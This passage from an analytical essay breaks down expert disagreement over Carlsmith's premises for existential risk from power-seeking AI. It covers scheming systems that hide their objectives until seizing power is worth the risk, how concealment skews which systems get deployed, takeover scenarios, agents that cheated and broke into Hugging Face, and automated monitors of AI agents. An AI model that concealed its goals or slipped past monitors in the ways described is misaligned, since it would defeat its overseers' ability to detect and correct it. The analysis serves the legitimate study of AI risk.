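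The superforecasters' Timelines estimate also calls for caution. In the same project, they gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies such a gap. If the superforecasters had given APS systems 40% too, their Timelines estimate would have been lower than Carlsmith's.

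Carlsmith says he has moved somewhat towards the superforecasters. He is particularly reluctant to defer to them on Catastrophe, which he regards as substantially a question for philosophy and ethics. His reluctance seems right, because the premise is mainly a value claim, and a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of good judgement about which futures are worth having.

### The spread on each premise

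Comparing everyone with Carlsmith treats his answers as the standard, which nobody else has to accept. A simple alternative is to divide the highest answer on each premise by the lowest. The table gives this ratio for the eight reviewers who gave complete answers, not counting Thorstad, whose figures are so low that he needs separate treatment. The fourth column repeats the calculation without the reviewer whose removal narrows the spread most, and the last column adds Thorstad to the original eight.

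| Premise | Lowest and highest | Highest ÷ lowest | With one reviewer removed | With Thorstad added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25%, 90% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Incentives | 50%, 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 15%, 80% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 800 |
| High-Impact Failures | 10%, 90% | 9.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Disempowerment | 20%, 95% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 190 |
| Catastrophe | 50%, 98% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

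High-Impact Failures has the widest spread, but only because of Anonymous 1's low answer. Without it, the lowest answer is Christian Tarsney's 40%, and the spread falls from 9 to about 2.3. The spread for Alignment Difficulty depends almost as much on Garfinkel's 15%. The spreads for Timelines and Disempowerment depend less on any one reviewer. At least two reviewers gave low answers on each, and the spread stays at 3 or more whichever reviewer is removed.

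We can use more of the data by comparing all eight reviewers with one another, which gives 28 pairs. Log-ratios can split each pair's total gap among the premises. If we average the shares, weighting each pair by the square of its total gap so that large disagreements count for more, Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty account for about 25% each, Timelines for 20%, High-Impact Failures for 17%, Catastrophe for 11% and Incentives for 2%. High-Impact Failures drops to fourth place because most of its spread comes from one reviewer, whose answers on the other premises largely offset it.

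#### Why Catastrophe looks less divisive than it is

Dividing one probability by another understates disagreement when one of them is near 100%. Nanda gives the Catastrophe premise 98% and Aschenbrenner gives it 50%, a ratio of only about 2. But Nanda puts the chance that the premise is false at 2%, and Aschenbrenner puts it at 50%. Nanda's odds are therefore 49 to 1 and Aschenbrenner's are 1 to 1, which differ by a factor of 49.

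The ratio of the highest odds to the lowest is 81 for High-Impact Failures, 76 for Disempowerment, 49 for Catastrophe, 27 for Timelines, 23 for Alignment Difficulty and 9 for Incentives. Catastrophe ranks third by this measure, up from fifth by ratio of probabilities, and Incentives is last by both. Ratios of probabilities are the right measure of how much a premise contributes to differences in the total, while ratios of odds better show how far apart two people's opinions are.

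*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise. It found opinion spread almost evenly on Timelines and agreement that Catastrophe is close to certain. The Timelines finding fits the table. The Catastrophe finding fits most of the reviewers reasonably well, but not Aschenbrenner, whose disagreement with Carlsmith on that premise accounts for more than a quarter of the gap between them.

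#### What Thorstad changes

Thorstad's overall probability is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. He gives Alignment Difficulty 0.1%, which accounts for 48% of the gap, and Disempowerment 0.5%, which accounts for another 35%. Incentives accounts for 11% and High-Impact Failures for 6%. He gives Timelines and Catastrophe slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith does.

Adding him raises the spread on Alignment Difficulty from 5.3 to 800 and on Disempowerment from 4.8 to 190. The reason for leaving him out is that his answers would dominate any average of log-ratios. But it would be odd to measure disagreement without the person who disagrees most, so the table should include both sets of figures.

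His 20% on Incentives matters more than its 11% share suggests. Without him, the reviewers disagree least about Incentives, since everyone else who answered gave it at least 50%. Including his answer raises the spread to 4.5, which is wider than the spread on Timelines.

Thorstad is not the only one to give Disempowerment a low probability. Anonymous 2 answers "far below 1%", and the superforecasters' median is 5%. On Alignment Difficulty, the next lowest answer after Thorstad's 0.1% is Garfinkel's 15%, and the superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith. The case for treating Disempowerment as a deep disagreement therefore holds without Thorstad's answer, but the figure of 800 for Alignment Difficulty is entirely due to him.

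### A second survey, and the limits of the first

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk on a similar set of premises. The questions assumed that AGI had been invented and did not set a 2070 deadline. They also added the premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. Fourteen respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert.

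The experts' average answers multiply to 29.6%, against 18.7% for all respondents. The Disempowerment averages are 76% for experts and 57% for everyone, by far the largest difference on any premise. Bates concludes that this premise drives almost all of the gap, but measured by log-ratios it accounts for about 62%, and the added step for 23%. Disempowerment still contributes far more than any other premise, among people who mostly had no part in Carlsmith's reviews. However, Bates acknowledges that some questions were ambiguous, and respondents chose whether to take part and whether to call themselves experts.

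Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, chose the reviewers, so they are not a random sample, and eight or nine people are too few to show what AI researchers in general think. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith worries that the people he talks to about the subject are "heavily selected for being concerned". The reviewers include some firm sceptics, but sceptics may still be over- or under-represented.

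Carlsmith also warns that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. This is most likely to happen with High-Impact Failures. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop where participants thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage in some takeover scenarios, including a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. A reviewer picturing such a takeover could give the premise a low probability without being more hopeful about AI than other reviewers.

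The log-ratios account for differences between the products of reviewers' answers, but some reviewers do not accept their product as their real view. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he puts the risk at 65%. The six premises therefore account for only 84% of the log-ratio between his stated total and the product of Carlsmith's answers, and the remaining 16% cannot be assigned to any premise. In the other complete rows, except the superforecasters', the product is close to the stated total.

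The latest of these forecasts date from 2023, before companies sold AI agents on a large scale and before the break-in at Hugging Face. Any of the reviewers may have changed their minds since making them, as Carlsmith had by May 2022.

There seem to be no newer forecasts of the six premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four factors of its own, but its figures for them are rough guesses because its authors knew of no expert estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the sources of their disagreement and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This finding does not show which premises the experts disagree on.

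Two other surveys asked for an overall probability of disaster, but not for probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University a slightly different version of the question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The gap between the two groups is about as large as the one between Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner, but without answers on the six premises, nobody can calculate how much each premise contributes to it.

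## Sorting reviewers' reasons by kind of claim

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both give Alignment Difficulty 40%, so the log-ratios show no disagreement between them on that premise, but they had different expectations about how AI systems would behave. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner explained that the vast majority of his 40% was for systems that are only "subtly misaligned", and very little was for systems that would keep up a deception for twenty years. Carlsmith replied that he did not see these as the main kinds of misalignment to consider.

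To find out what a reviewer's number stands for, we have to read the reasons behind it.

### Coding the reasons

Each reason can be sorted in four steps.

1. Pick out what the reviewer offers as a reason to be more or less worried. Leave out requests for clearer definitions.
2. Apply the test used for the premises, by asking what would have to change for the reason to fail. Here the answer may also be a judgement of value.
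3. Note which premise the reason bears on.
4. Mark the reason as doubtful if it depends on two kinds of claim about equally, or if the reviewer put it too briefly to settle the matter.

Aschenbrenner suggests, for example, that if a misaligned system ran amok, the US Navy could stop shipments of computing hardware and missiles could destroy its data centres. This reason is doubtful because the response would fail if the government hesitated (a human decision) or if the system could manage with the hardware it already had (a matter of capability).

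A few reasons don't fit any of the three kinds of claim. Kokotajlo argues that readers should defer at least a little to the pessimists, which is a claim about whose judgement to trust. He and Soares also object to multiplying the probabilities of so many stages, which concerns how the estimate is calculated.

The codes for Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Soares are the best supported, because all three argued at length and Carlsmith answered them point by point. Soares's exchange with him appeared as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland's code is based on an argument he published separately. The codes for the other eight come from the short summaries of objections that Carlsmith published beside their probabilities. These summaries usually show what kind of claim a reviewer had in mind, but not always which premise it affected. The coding excludes the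 superforecasters' figures because they are medians, with no single set of reasons behind them.

### Training power-seeking away

Garfinkel called Alignment Difficulty his most important disagreement with Carlsmith, and his reasons are mostly about disposition. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he described a toy self-driving car that first either turns its engine on or leaves it off. If the engine is on, the car can then change its speed by various amounts for several more moments. The engine is off in only one possible course of events and on in a great many, so for almost any goal the car might have, the best plan starts with turning on the engine.

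But if people give the car negative feedback whenever it starts the engine, it soon learns to leave the engine off. Finer speed control would add vastly more courses of events with the engine on, but wouldn't make the training harder. Garfinkel concluded that, at least in this simple case, we can learn nothing from an action's usefulness about how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

Garfinkel then considered how this training might fail in a more complicated world. As in his fire exit example, a system may learn to avoid only the particular cases its trainers penalised. But if they had penalised anything coercive or violent, he thought the training would have to fail on an extremely large scale for the system to attempt world conquest. Very few of the ways a system could behave would amount to *successful* conquest, so random error is unlikely to produce that behaviour.

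Trainers can also reward the wrong thing by mistake. In one experiment, people gave positive feedback to a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object. Garfinkel found it hard to see how this kind of mistake could lead to catastrophe, because an AI would go through many stages of clumsy, visible attempts at conquest before it became competent at it, and trainers would have to keep rewarding those attempts for a long time.

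Carlsmith replied that he was not assuming that trainers would reward visibly bad behaviour. His main worry was still the scheming system, whose good behaviour comes from "bad internal cognition". Suppose early training gives a science AI the objective of learning as much science as it can. The system later works out that harming people for its research would fail now but might succeed once nobody could stop it. It then behaves well for the rest of training, so the trainers never see a clumsy attempt. Carlsmith granted that training might not produce such an objective, and that people might detect the deception.

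Garfinkel had already conceded that planning might make a difference. He compared a system without planning to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would notice the early failures. A system that rehearses its plans in an internal simulation nobody can read might get much further without being noticed.

They also disagreed about what human behaviour shows. Carlsmith had observed that people's power-seeking fits the instrumental convergence hypothesis. Garfinkel answered that evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI developers would almost never reward such behaviour. As he recalled, high-end estimates of violent death imply that people who passed on their genes committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. He argued that most people still treat many violent acts as out of the question despite this history,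 so consistent negative feedback should work even better for AI systems.

Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But a system that has learned not to kill people might do the nearest thing its training did not cover, such as freezing them. Developers also want systems to do some things that resemble power-seeking, such as gathering useful information, so they can't penalise all such behaviour.

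Garfinkel prefers to talk about an AI system's behaviour, and Carlsmith about its objectives. Carlsmith noticed that this choice affects how likely power-seeking seems. World conquest seems unlikely when it is described as one odd pattern of behaviour among countless others, which feedback can push a system away from. It seems a natural result when the system is described by its objectives, because so many objectives that fit its past behaviour would be easier to reach with more power. The choice of description can't settle which view is right, but it could help to train a system against one form of power-seeking and then give it a new opportunity for another.

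The Hugging Face break-in is an imperfect test because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Cheating is very different from murder, but the case suggests that developers will find it harder to give consistent feedback than the toy car example implies.

#### Other doubts about motives

Thorstad, who gives Alignment Difficulty a probability of 0.1%, wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. His later paper on power-seeking theorems examined the result by Turner and colleagues and a model from 2015. He notes that Soares, who gave the highest alignment figure of any reviewer (95%), co-wrote the 2015 model. Thorstad's request for more argument is clearly about disposition, but it doesn't imply a particular probability. Someone could agree that nobody has shown that AI systems would seek power and still put the chance well above 0.1%, since the opposite hasn't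 been shown either.

Levinstein pointed out that humans aren't especially power-seeking. If so, intelligence and planning do not always lead to strong power-seeking. Levinstein still gave Alignment Difficulty a probability of 65%, so this doubt can't have lowered the estimate much.

Wallace's reason is mainly a claim about engineers' capabilities, although it refers to AI goals. He suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build APS systems at all, and he doubts that developers will teach goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers who don't understand goals won't be able to build a dangerous system. His claim would fail if engineers could build an APS system without understanding its goals, whatever those goals were. His doubt about training data also concerns how systems acquire their dispositions.

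Anonymous 1 raised a similar possibility, that developers may need better control over AI decision-making before they can make systems more capable. Yet Anonymous 1 gives Alignment Difficulty 80% and Wallace gives it 30%. Later evidence counts somewhat against both possibilities, because OpenAI built agents skilled enough to break into Hugging Face without having much control over how they used those skills. Wallace could reply that such agents are not yet APS systems and that the need for understanding will become pressing later.

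### Rivals and computing power

Aschenbrenner disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about correction and catastrophe. He saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His example was China, which he considered very misaligned and probably power-seeking, but restrained by competition despite having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He expected competition to restrain a misaligned APS system too, because the system would appear in a world already full of other AI systems, such as specialised programs that defend computer networks, and people could set one AI system to fight another.

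Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems might not help humans. If several powerful systems each tried to maximise clicks on a different website, and were so evenly matched that none could defeat the rest, they would limit one another's power. But people, unable to compete with any of them, would still lose control.

So people have to remain competitive themselves. They might do this by building aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones. If they couldn't, they would have to rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good network security and existing armies. Carlsmith thought these would be a temporary fix at best if the strongest systems kept improving, and he suspected this was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner. He also had doubts about ordering one misaligned system to fight another, because people who wanted their system to win would have reason to give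 it more resources and freedom, although they could not trust it.

Most of the dispute over Aschenbrenner's talk of rivals is about capability, though it sounds political, because even determined governments could lose if their tools were too weak. His argument about computing power involves capability and human decisions more evenly. Carlsmith made a capability point when he noted that training uses far more computing power than running the finished system, so a dangerous system might not need a large share of the world's supply. He also made points about human decisions, saying that officials might not be sure anything was wrong, or might think the downsides of interfering were too great.

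Aschenbrenner also expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, which would give people time to gain experience and build tools. He thought long-range planning would be much harder to achieve than human-level language use. By 2026 companies were selling agents that plan, so the delay may be shorter than he expected. However, planning an afternoon's programming is much easier than planning a deception that lasts for years.

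### Warning shots

Soares gives two different kinds of reason for expecting little help from warning shots. One is that he thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. In his analogy, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a project that fourteen-year-olds could help with in the same time. If AI improved quickly enough, it could pass through the range between those two levels of capability over a weekend, and there might be no large warning before the catastrophe.

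His other reason is about human decisions. He described the coronavirus pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world would fail to learn from it. In particular, he did not expect a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas enormous businesses would defend AI.

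Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. He then imagined an AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before an extreme effort, such as switching off the whole internet, brings it under control. He could easily picture research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

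Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but did not expect it to happen, because the system would have to fall within what he considered a narrow range of capability. So they hardly disagreed about how people would act in this scenario, but they still disagreed about how suddenly AI systems would become more capable. Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's view on that point too. He was thinking of revising his figure for Disempowerment, because humanity might lose control altogether in more of the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage.

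Kokotajlo gives the same two kinds of reason. He thinks there are many ways to miss out on a suitable warning, and he is pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond to one.

Anonymous 1 expects warning shots and feedback to prevent large failures, and thinks Carlsmith's comparison with climate change is misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. Anonymous 2 suggests that useful warnings might come from human misuse of AI. If so, people could start tightening their defences after someone used an obedient system to commit a crime, before any system had sought power for itself.

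#### Two lessons from one pandemic

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He complained that regulators had halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over tiny risks. He also complained that no country in 2020 had used human challenge trials, which test a vaccine faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, though he thought they could have given a country a huge advantage over its competitors. If governments were that cautious even when it meant giving up so much, he expected them to shut down dangerous AI systems too. Carlsmith found this point helpful but offered gain-of-function research as an example on the other side.

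Aschenbrenner and Soares could both be right about the pandemic. Government inaction keeps a new vaccine off the market but allows risky research to continue. AI companies train and sell their systems without the kind of permission a vaccine needs, so inaction would usually favour the companies. The Johnson & Johnson case is better evidence for Aschenbrenner, because regulators intervened when people were already receiving the vaccine.

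OpenAI's conduct around the Hugging Face break-in partly supports each of them. Staff let the tests continue after early alerts, but the company stopped all use of the research model once the harm was clear. We can't infer much from either response about what governments would do if the system were earning billions.

#### Optimism under two different premises

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner both expect people to contain failures, but they apply this expectation to different premises. Anonymous 1 gives High-Impact Failures 10% because they expect people to act before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, and thinks disempowerment is 90% likely if people have failed to prevent even that. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures but gives Disempowerment only 20%, because he expects people to act after such failures.

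Multiplying the two premises shows how similar their views are:

- Anonymous 1: 10% × 90% = 9%
- Aschenbrenner: 65% × 20% = 13%
- Carlsmith: 65% × 40% = 26%

The result for Garfinkel, who found the two premises hard to judge separately, is 15%. At the high end, Lifland's answers give 72% and Kokotajlo's about 86%. Among the eight reviewers with complete answers, again leaving out Thorstad, the ratio of the highest result to the lowest is 9.5. After removing whichever reviewer narrows the spread most, the ratio is still 6.6, compared with 2.0 for Alignment Difficulty. So the wide spread on High-Impact Failures is not just the result of one unusual answer. When we combine that premise with Disempowerment, several reviewers are at each end of the range.

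### Careless deployment

Soares gives 95% to a version of Alignment Difficulty. He expects alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody else deploying one, but he doesn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem people have solved. He compares hoping for easy alignment to hoping that one's code won't have bugs.

He also suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith came from the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy". He thought developers might deploy a system even if it didn't look especially good. They might find it drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer appeared in their shallow tests, and then carry on. Or they might deploy a system they knew was unsafe because a foreign government had a copy and was about to use it even more recklessly.

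Carlsmith found the race with a foreign government easy to imagine. But he expected a much bigger reaction than another round of training if the head of a laboratory saw a system planning to kill everyone. He also expected developers to spend years working with dangerous but still manageable systems, learning from each limited release. He thought it misleading to picture developers pressing one big red button without knowing what will happen.

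These reasons for a high figure on Alignment Difficulty are mostly about people. Soares also makes a disposition claim when he points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still invented condoms.

Nanda's objection is also about people. He thought that Carlsmith, in his chapter on deployment, treated decision-makers too much as rational agents weighing costs and benefits, and paid too little attention to their biases. Better incentives would not be enough if developers persuaded themselves that their system was safe. Nanda gives Alignment Difficulty 70%, but his point could equally raise the probability of High-Impact Failures.

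Lifland is more concerned with the number of developers. He argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of systems will disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. He compares reaching that state to playing a board game, where players aim for positions that make a later win likely. Avoiding disaster this year doesn't put the world in such a position if more developers will be able to cause one next year. For example, if the chance of a fatal deployment were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 64%.

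Carlsmith accepted that his report could have stressed the need for such a state. But he thought forecasting "win conditions" in general would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse perfectly aligned AI systems. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

Levinstein raises a different possibility, that people might give AI systems power voluntarily. This is a human decision claim, but it could count for or against Carlsmith's argument. Disempowerment becomes more likely if people hand over power in ignorance, but if they do it knowingly and after careful thought, the result might not be disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense.

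### Whether losing power would be so bad

Tarsney's reason for assigning the Catastrophe premise a probability of 80% is the clearest value claim in the reviews. He thinks it is plausible that, in cases where AI systems disempower humanity, people had refused to give them power they ought to have given. Garfinkel made a similar point about people who might mistreat AI systems.

Aschenbrenner's 50% for the same premise is harder to sort. He reasons that people would fight hard against a system with terrible objectives and would probably win, so the systems that gained power would mostly be ones people hadn't minded enough to stop. He imagines a system that maximises economic output, properly understood, and neglects opera. He compares this outcome to a political party one dislikes winning power, and thinks such a system might even do better than present-day society.

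Carlsmith rejected the first step. He thought that in most worlds where the earlier premises hold, people would want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also expected a small flaw in an objective to matter enormously once a powerful system pursued it to the extreme. For example, economic output and human welfare are correlated now, but they might not be under an all-out effort to maximise output.

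This part of the dispute is mainly about what people could prevent and what goals the victorious AI systems would have. Value judgments matter only when we ask how bad a rich world with little opera would be.

Aschenbrenner adds that AI systems might have better values than ours. He argues that even a crude process like evolution produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and that a more intelligent system might be better at knowing what is right. He would halve the probability of catastrophe for this reason. Carlsmith does not believe that a system trained to maximise clicks would acquire anything like human morality. He also thinks that the right values for us to pursue depend closely on what we happen to care about. Aschenbrenner's reason is hard to classify because it combines a prediction about what training produces with a philosophical view about what makes values better.

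### Where the disagreements fall

The reviews suggest that reviewers largely agree about Incentives, disagree about human decisions in High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, and disagree about AI motives mainly under Alignment Difficulty. The reasons they give support only part of this pattern.

The Incentives claim holds up best. Besides his published probabilities, Soares's comments give rough figures of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six premises, which multiply to 69%. His 100% for Incentives puts him with the majority. Only Thorstad goes below 50%, and he wanted more clarity about planning and about how much strategic awareness a system needs. This suggests that his low figure reflects technical doubt more than confidence in human restraint. Anonymous 1 suggests that demand for machine learning might slow, which is a doubt about customers, and 2026 sales are evidence against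 this. Reviewers who give the same figure can have different reasons. Aschenbrenner gives most weight to usefulness, because explosive economic growth may require APS systems, while Garfinkel relies mainly on the available techniques.

High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment contain the widest disagreement about how people would respond, but capability matters there more than the pattern suggests. Soares's narrow range, Aschenbrenner's defensive AI systems and Levinstein's interest in the balance between aligned and misaligned AI all largely concern who would be stronger. Levinstein also mentions advantages humans might have apart from intelligence.

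The pattern fits Alignment Difficulty only in part. Garfinkel and Thorstad, who give the two lowest figures, do argue about AI motives. Soares and Nanda give high figures and argue largely about careless or biased people. The two sides may not contradict each other, because careful feedback could remove power-seeking, as Garfinkel expects, and hurried developers could still fail to provide it. An experiment showing that careful training works should reassure someone who doubted that it would, but it would do little for someone who doubts that developers will be careful.

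Aschenbrenner is the clearest exception. His disagreement with Carlsmith about AI motives affects his figure for Catastrophe, where he expects the systems in charge to be only slightly misaligned. It does not affect his figure for Alignment Difficulty.

In the table, "less" marks a reason to be less worried and "more" a reason to be more worried. A question mark means the code is doubtful, and a dash means the reviewer's main objections include no reason of that kind.

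| Reviewer | Capability | Disposition | Human decisions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Less: defensive AI and control of computing power (?) | Less: most misalignment will be subtle | Less: governments are cautious about new technology | Less: AI values may be better (?) |
| Garfinkel | – | Less: feedback can train power-seeking away | More: people may use systems they know to be misaligned | Less: losing power by accident may be better than keeping it |
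| Kokotajlo | More: APS systems may come soon | – | More: a poor response, with few suitable warnings (?) | – |
| Levinstein | Less: aligned AI and other human advantages (?) | Less: humans aren't especially power-seeking | Unclear: people may hand over power voluntarily | – |
| Lifland | – | – | More: many developers would all have to hold back | – |
| Nanda | – | – | More: decision-makers have biases | – |
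| Soares | More: little room between large damage and total defeat | More: training may not produce the intended goals | More: careless deployment and wasted warnings | – |
| Tarsney | – | – | – | Less: people perhaps should have shared power |
| Thorstad | Less: unclear how much planning and awareness are needed (?) | Less: too little argument for instrumental convergence | – | – |
| Wallace | Less: engineers must understand goals to build APS systems (?) | Less: crude training data won't be what sets goals (?) | – | – |
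| Anonymous 1 | Less: engineers may need better control to make progress (?) | – | Less: warnings and feedback prevent large failures | – |
| Anonymous 2 | – | – | Less: misuse may provide early warnings (?) | – |

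## Where the three kinds depend on one another

Nine of the codes for the reviewers' reasons have a question mark, mostly because the reason depends on two kinds of claim. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the sorting is unsound. If AI systems influence what people decide, and people's decisions shape AI systems, it may seem pointless to separate claims about AI from claims about human decisions.

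### Concealment

A system that hides its objectives changes what its developers believe about it, and so whether they release it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers deploy a misaligned system 10% of the time if they detect the problem and 90% of the time if they don't. The share they deploy then depends on how often they detect it:

- Detection at 50%: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50% deployed
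- Detection at 10%, because the systems conceal the problem: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 90% = 82% deployed

The developers are no more reckless in the second case, because they respond to what they know in the same way. Someone who only counted releases might still conclude that they had become careless.

The sorting still works if the human decision claim is about how developers respond to what they know, which here means the 10% and the 90%. The detection rate is a separate claim that mixes all three kinds, because it depends on whether the system is disposed to hide its objectives, how good it is at hiding them, and how hard people look.

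Keeping the claims apart also helps in choosing a remedy. If developers stopped deploying every system they knew to be misaligned, deployment would fall from 50% to 45% without concealment, but only from 82% to 81% with it. A rule that halved the 90% deployment rate for systems in which developers had found nothing wrong would cut the 82% to about 42%. But it would also be expensive, because many of the systems held back would be harmless.

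Developers' decisions also affect which misaligned systems get released. Suppose half of all misaligned systems conceal their misalignment, with the detection rates above. Concealers then make up 62% of the misaligned systems that developers release. If better tests catch 90% of those that don't conceal it, developers release fewer misaligned systems, but 82% of those released are concealers. Laboratory evidence about the typical misaligned system would therefore understate how deceptive the released ones are.

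How much this matters depends on how common concealment is. Carlsmith is unsure, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he suggests that a system could conceal its objectives long after release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. That might happen when other misaligned systems had already thrown society into disorder. Failures could then occur together, which a calculation that treated each system as an independent risk would miss.

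### Developers choose the training

A claim about what an AI system can do or would do is a claim about the system, even if those properties all result from developers' choices of data, rewards and tests. Similarly, an engineer decides how thick to make the beams of a bridge, but the claim that the bridge will hold ten tonnes is about the bridge. Asking the engineer would only tell us what she intended, so somebody has to load the bridge with ten tonnes to find out whether she succeeded.

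AI developers have much less control over their results than bridge engineers do. OpenAI chose training that made its agents cheat more often, apparently without anyone there choosing that result. We could find out how often the agents would cheat by testing them, but not by reading a complete record of the company's decisions.

The objection does have some force. Calling a disposition the system's own doesn't excuse the people who produced it. And when a claim is about systems that don't exist yet, a forecast of their dispositions is partly a forecast of how people will train them. Suppose careful training produces a power-seeking system 5% of the time and careless training does so 40% of the time. One forecaster expects developers to train 80% of systems carefully, and another expects only 20%:

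- First forecaster: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%
- Second forecaster: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

The two forecasters agree completely about what each kind of training produces but disagree about which kind people will use, so they seem to disagree about what AI systems will want. A disposition claim about future systems should therefore name the training it assumes, so that the choice of training can be a separate human decision claim. "Ordinary training" in the list of components is too vague for this if the forecasters expect different kinds of training to be ordinary in 2060.

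### When AI systems make the decisions

Some of the decisions that shape AI systems may soon pass to AI systems themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution.

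Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and AI models did much of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If that model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% is too high. The figure covers research tasks, so it is weak evidence about who decides whether to release a model.

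Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more relevant to human control. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed from August, or over 21,000 in total. Monitoring also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 reach a human.

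When an agent misbehaves, a person usually gets to decide what to do only if the automated checks pass the case on. The claim that people would step in before the damage grew therefore depends on human decisions, but also on how good the monitors are and, if the monitors are AI systems, on what they are disposed to report.

#### A human decision in name only

Suppose an AI system writes the safety report on a new model and recommends releasing it, and a manager approves the release. We can test whose decision this is by holding either the system or the manager fixed and varying the other. If the manager would have followed any recommendation the system made, the release depends on the system's capability and disposition, even though a human approved it. If she would have refused after reading a worrying passage in the report, the release also depends on her.

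Planting serious faults in some of the reports would distinguish these cases better than counting alone how often managers overrule the system. A manager who rejects 1% of recommendations may be inattentive, or the recommendations may be good. A manager who stops 40 out of 50 faulty releases is still making decisions, while one who stops two is mostly passing on the system's decisions.

Outsiders might be able to run such a test. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees.

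The pressure to cut out slow human review may already be building. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has described a future in which people keep control of the overall direction while a firm of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do without AI. Employees might still set the firm's goals, but they could review very few of the choices made in pursuing them.

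A decision that has passed to an AI system should be split into a human part and an AI part. Handing it over and choosing how much review to keep are human decisions. What the system does with its authority depends on its dispositions and capabilities. If the owner of the small firm lets his bookkeeper choose the auditor, the owner is responsible for a foolish arrangement, but we need to know about the bookkeeper to predict which auditor the firm will get.

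If Claude leads part of its successor's training, the successor's dispositions may depend partly on Claude's. By Anthropic's own measure, people still supervise all of this work, so they could in principle catch a problem before it reached the successor.

### The European Union's classification

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts the sources of risk differently. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these companies must examine more than their models' capabilities. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists 14 model capabilities, 10 model propensities, and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources".

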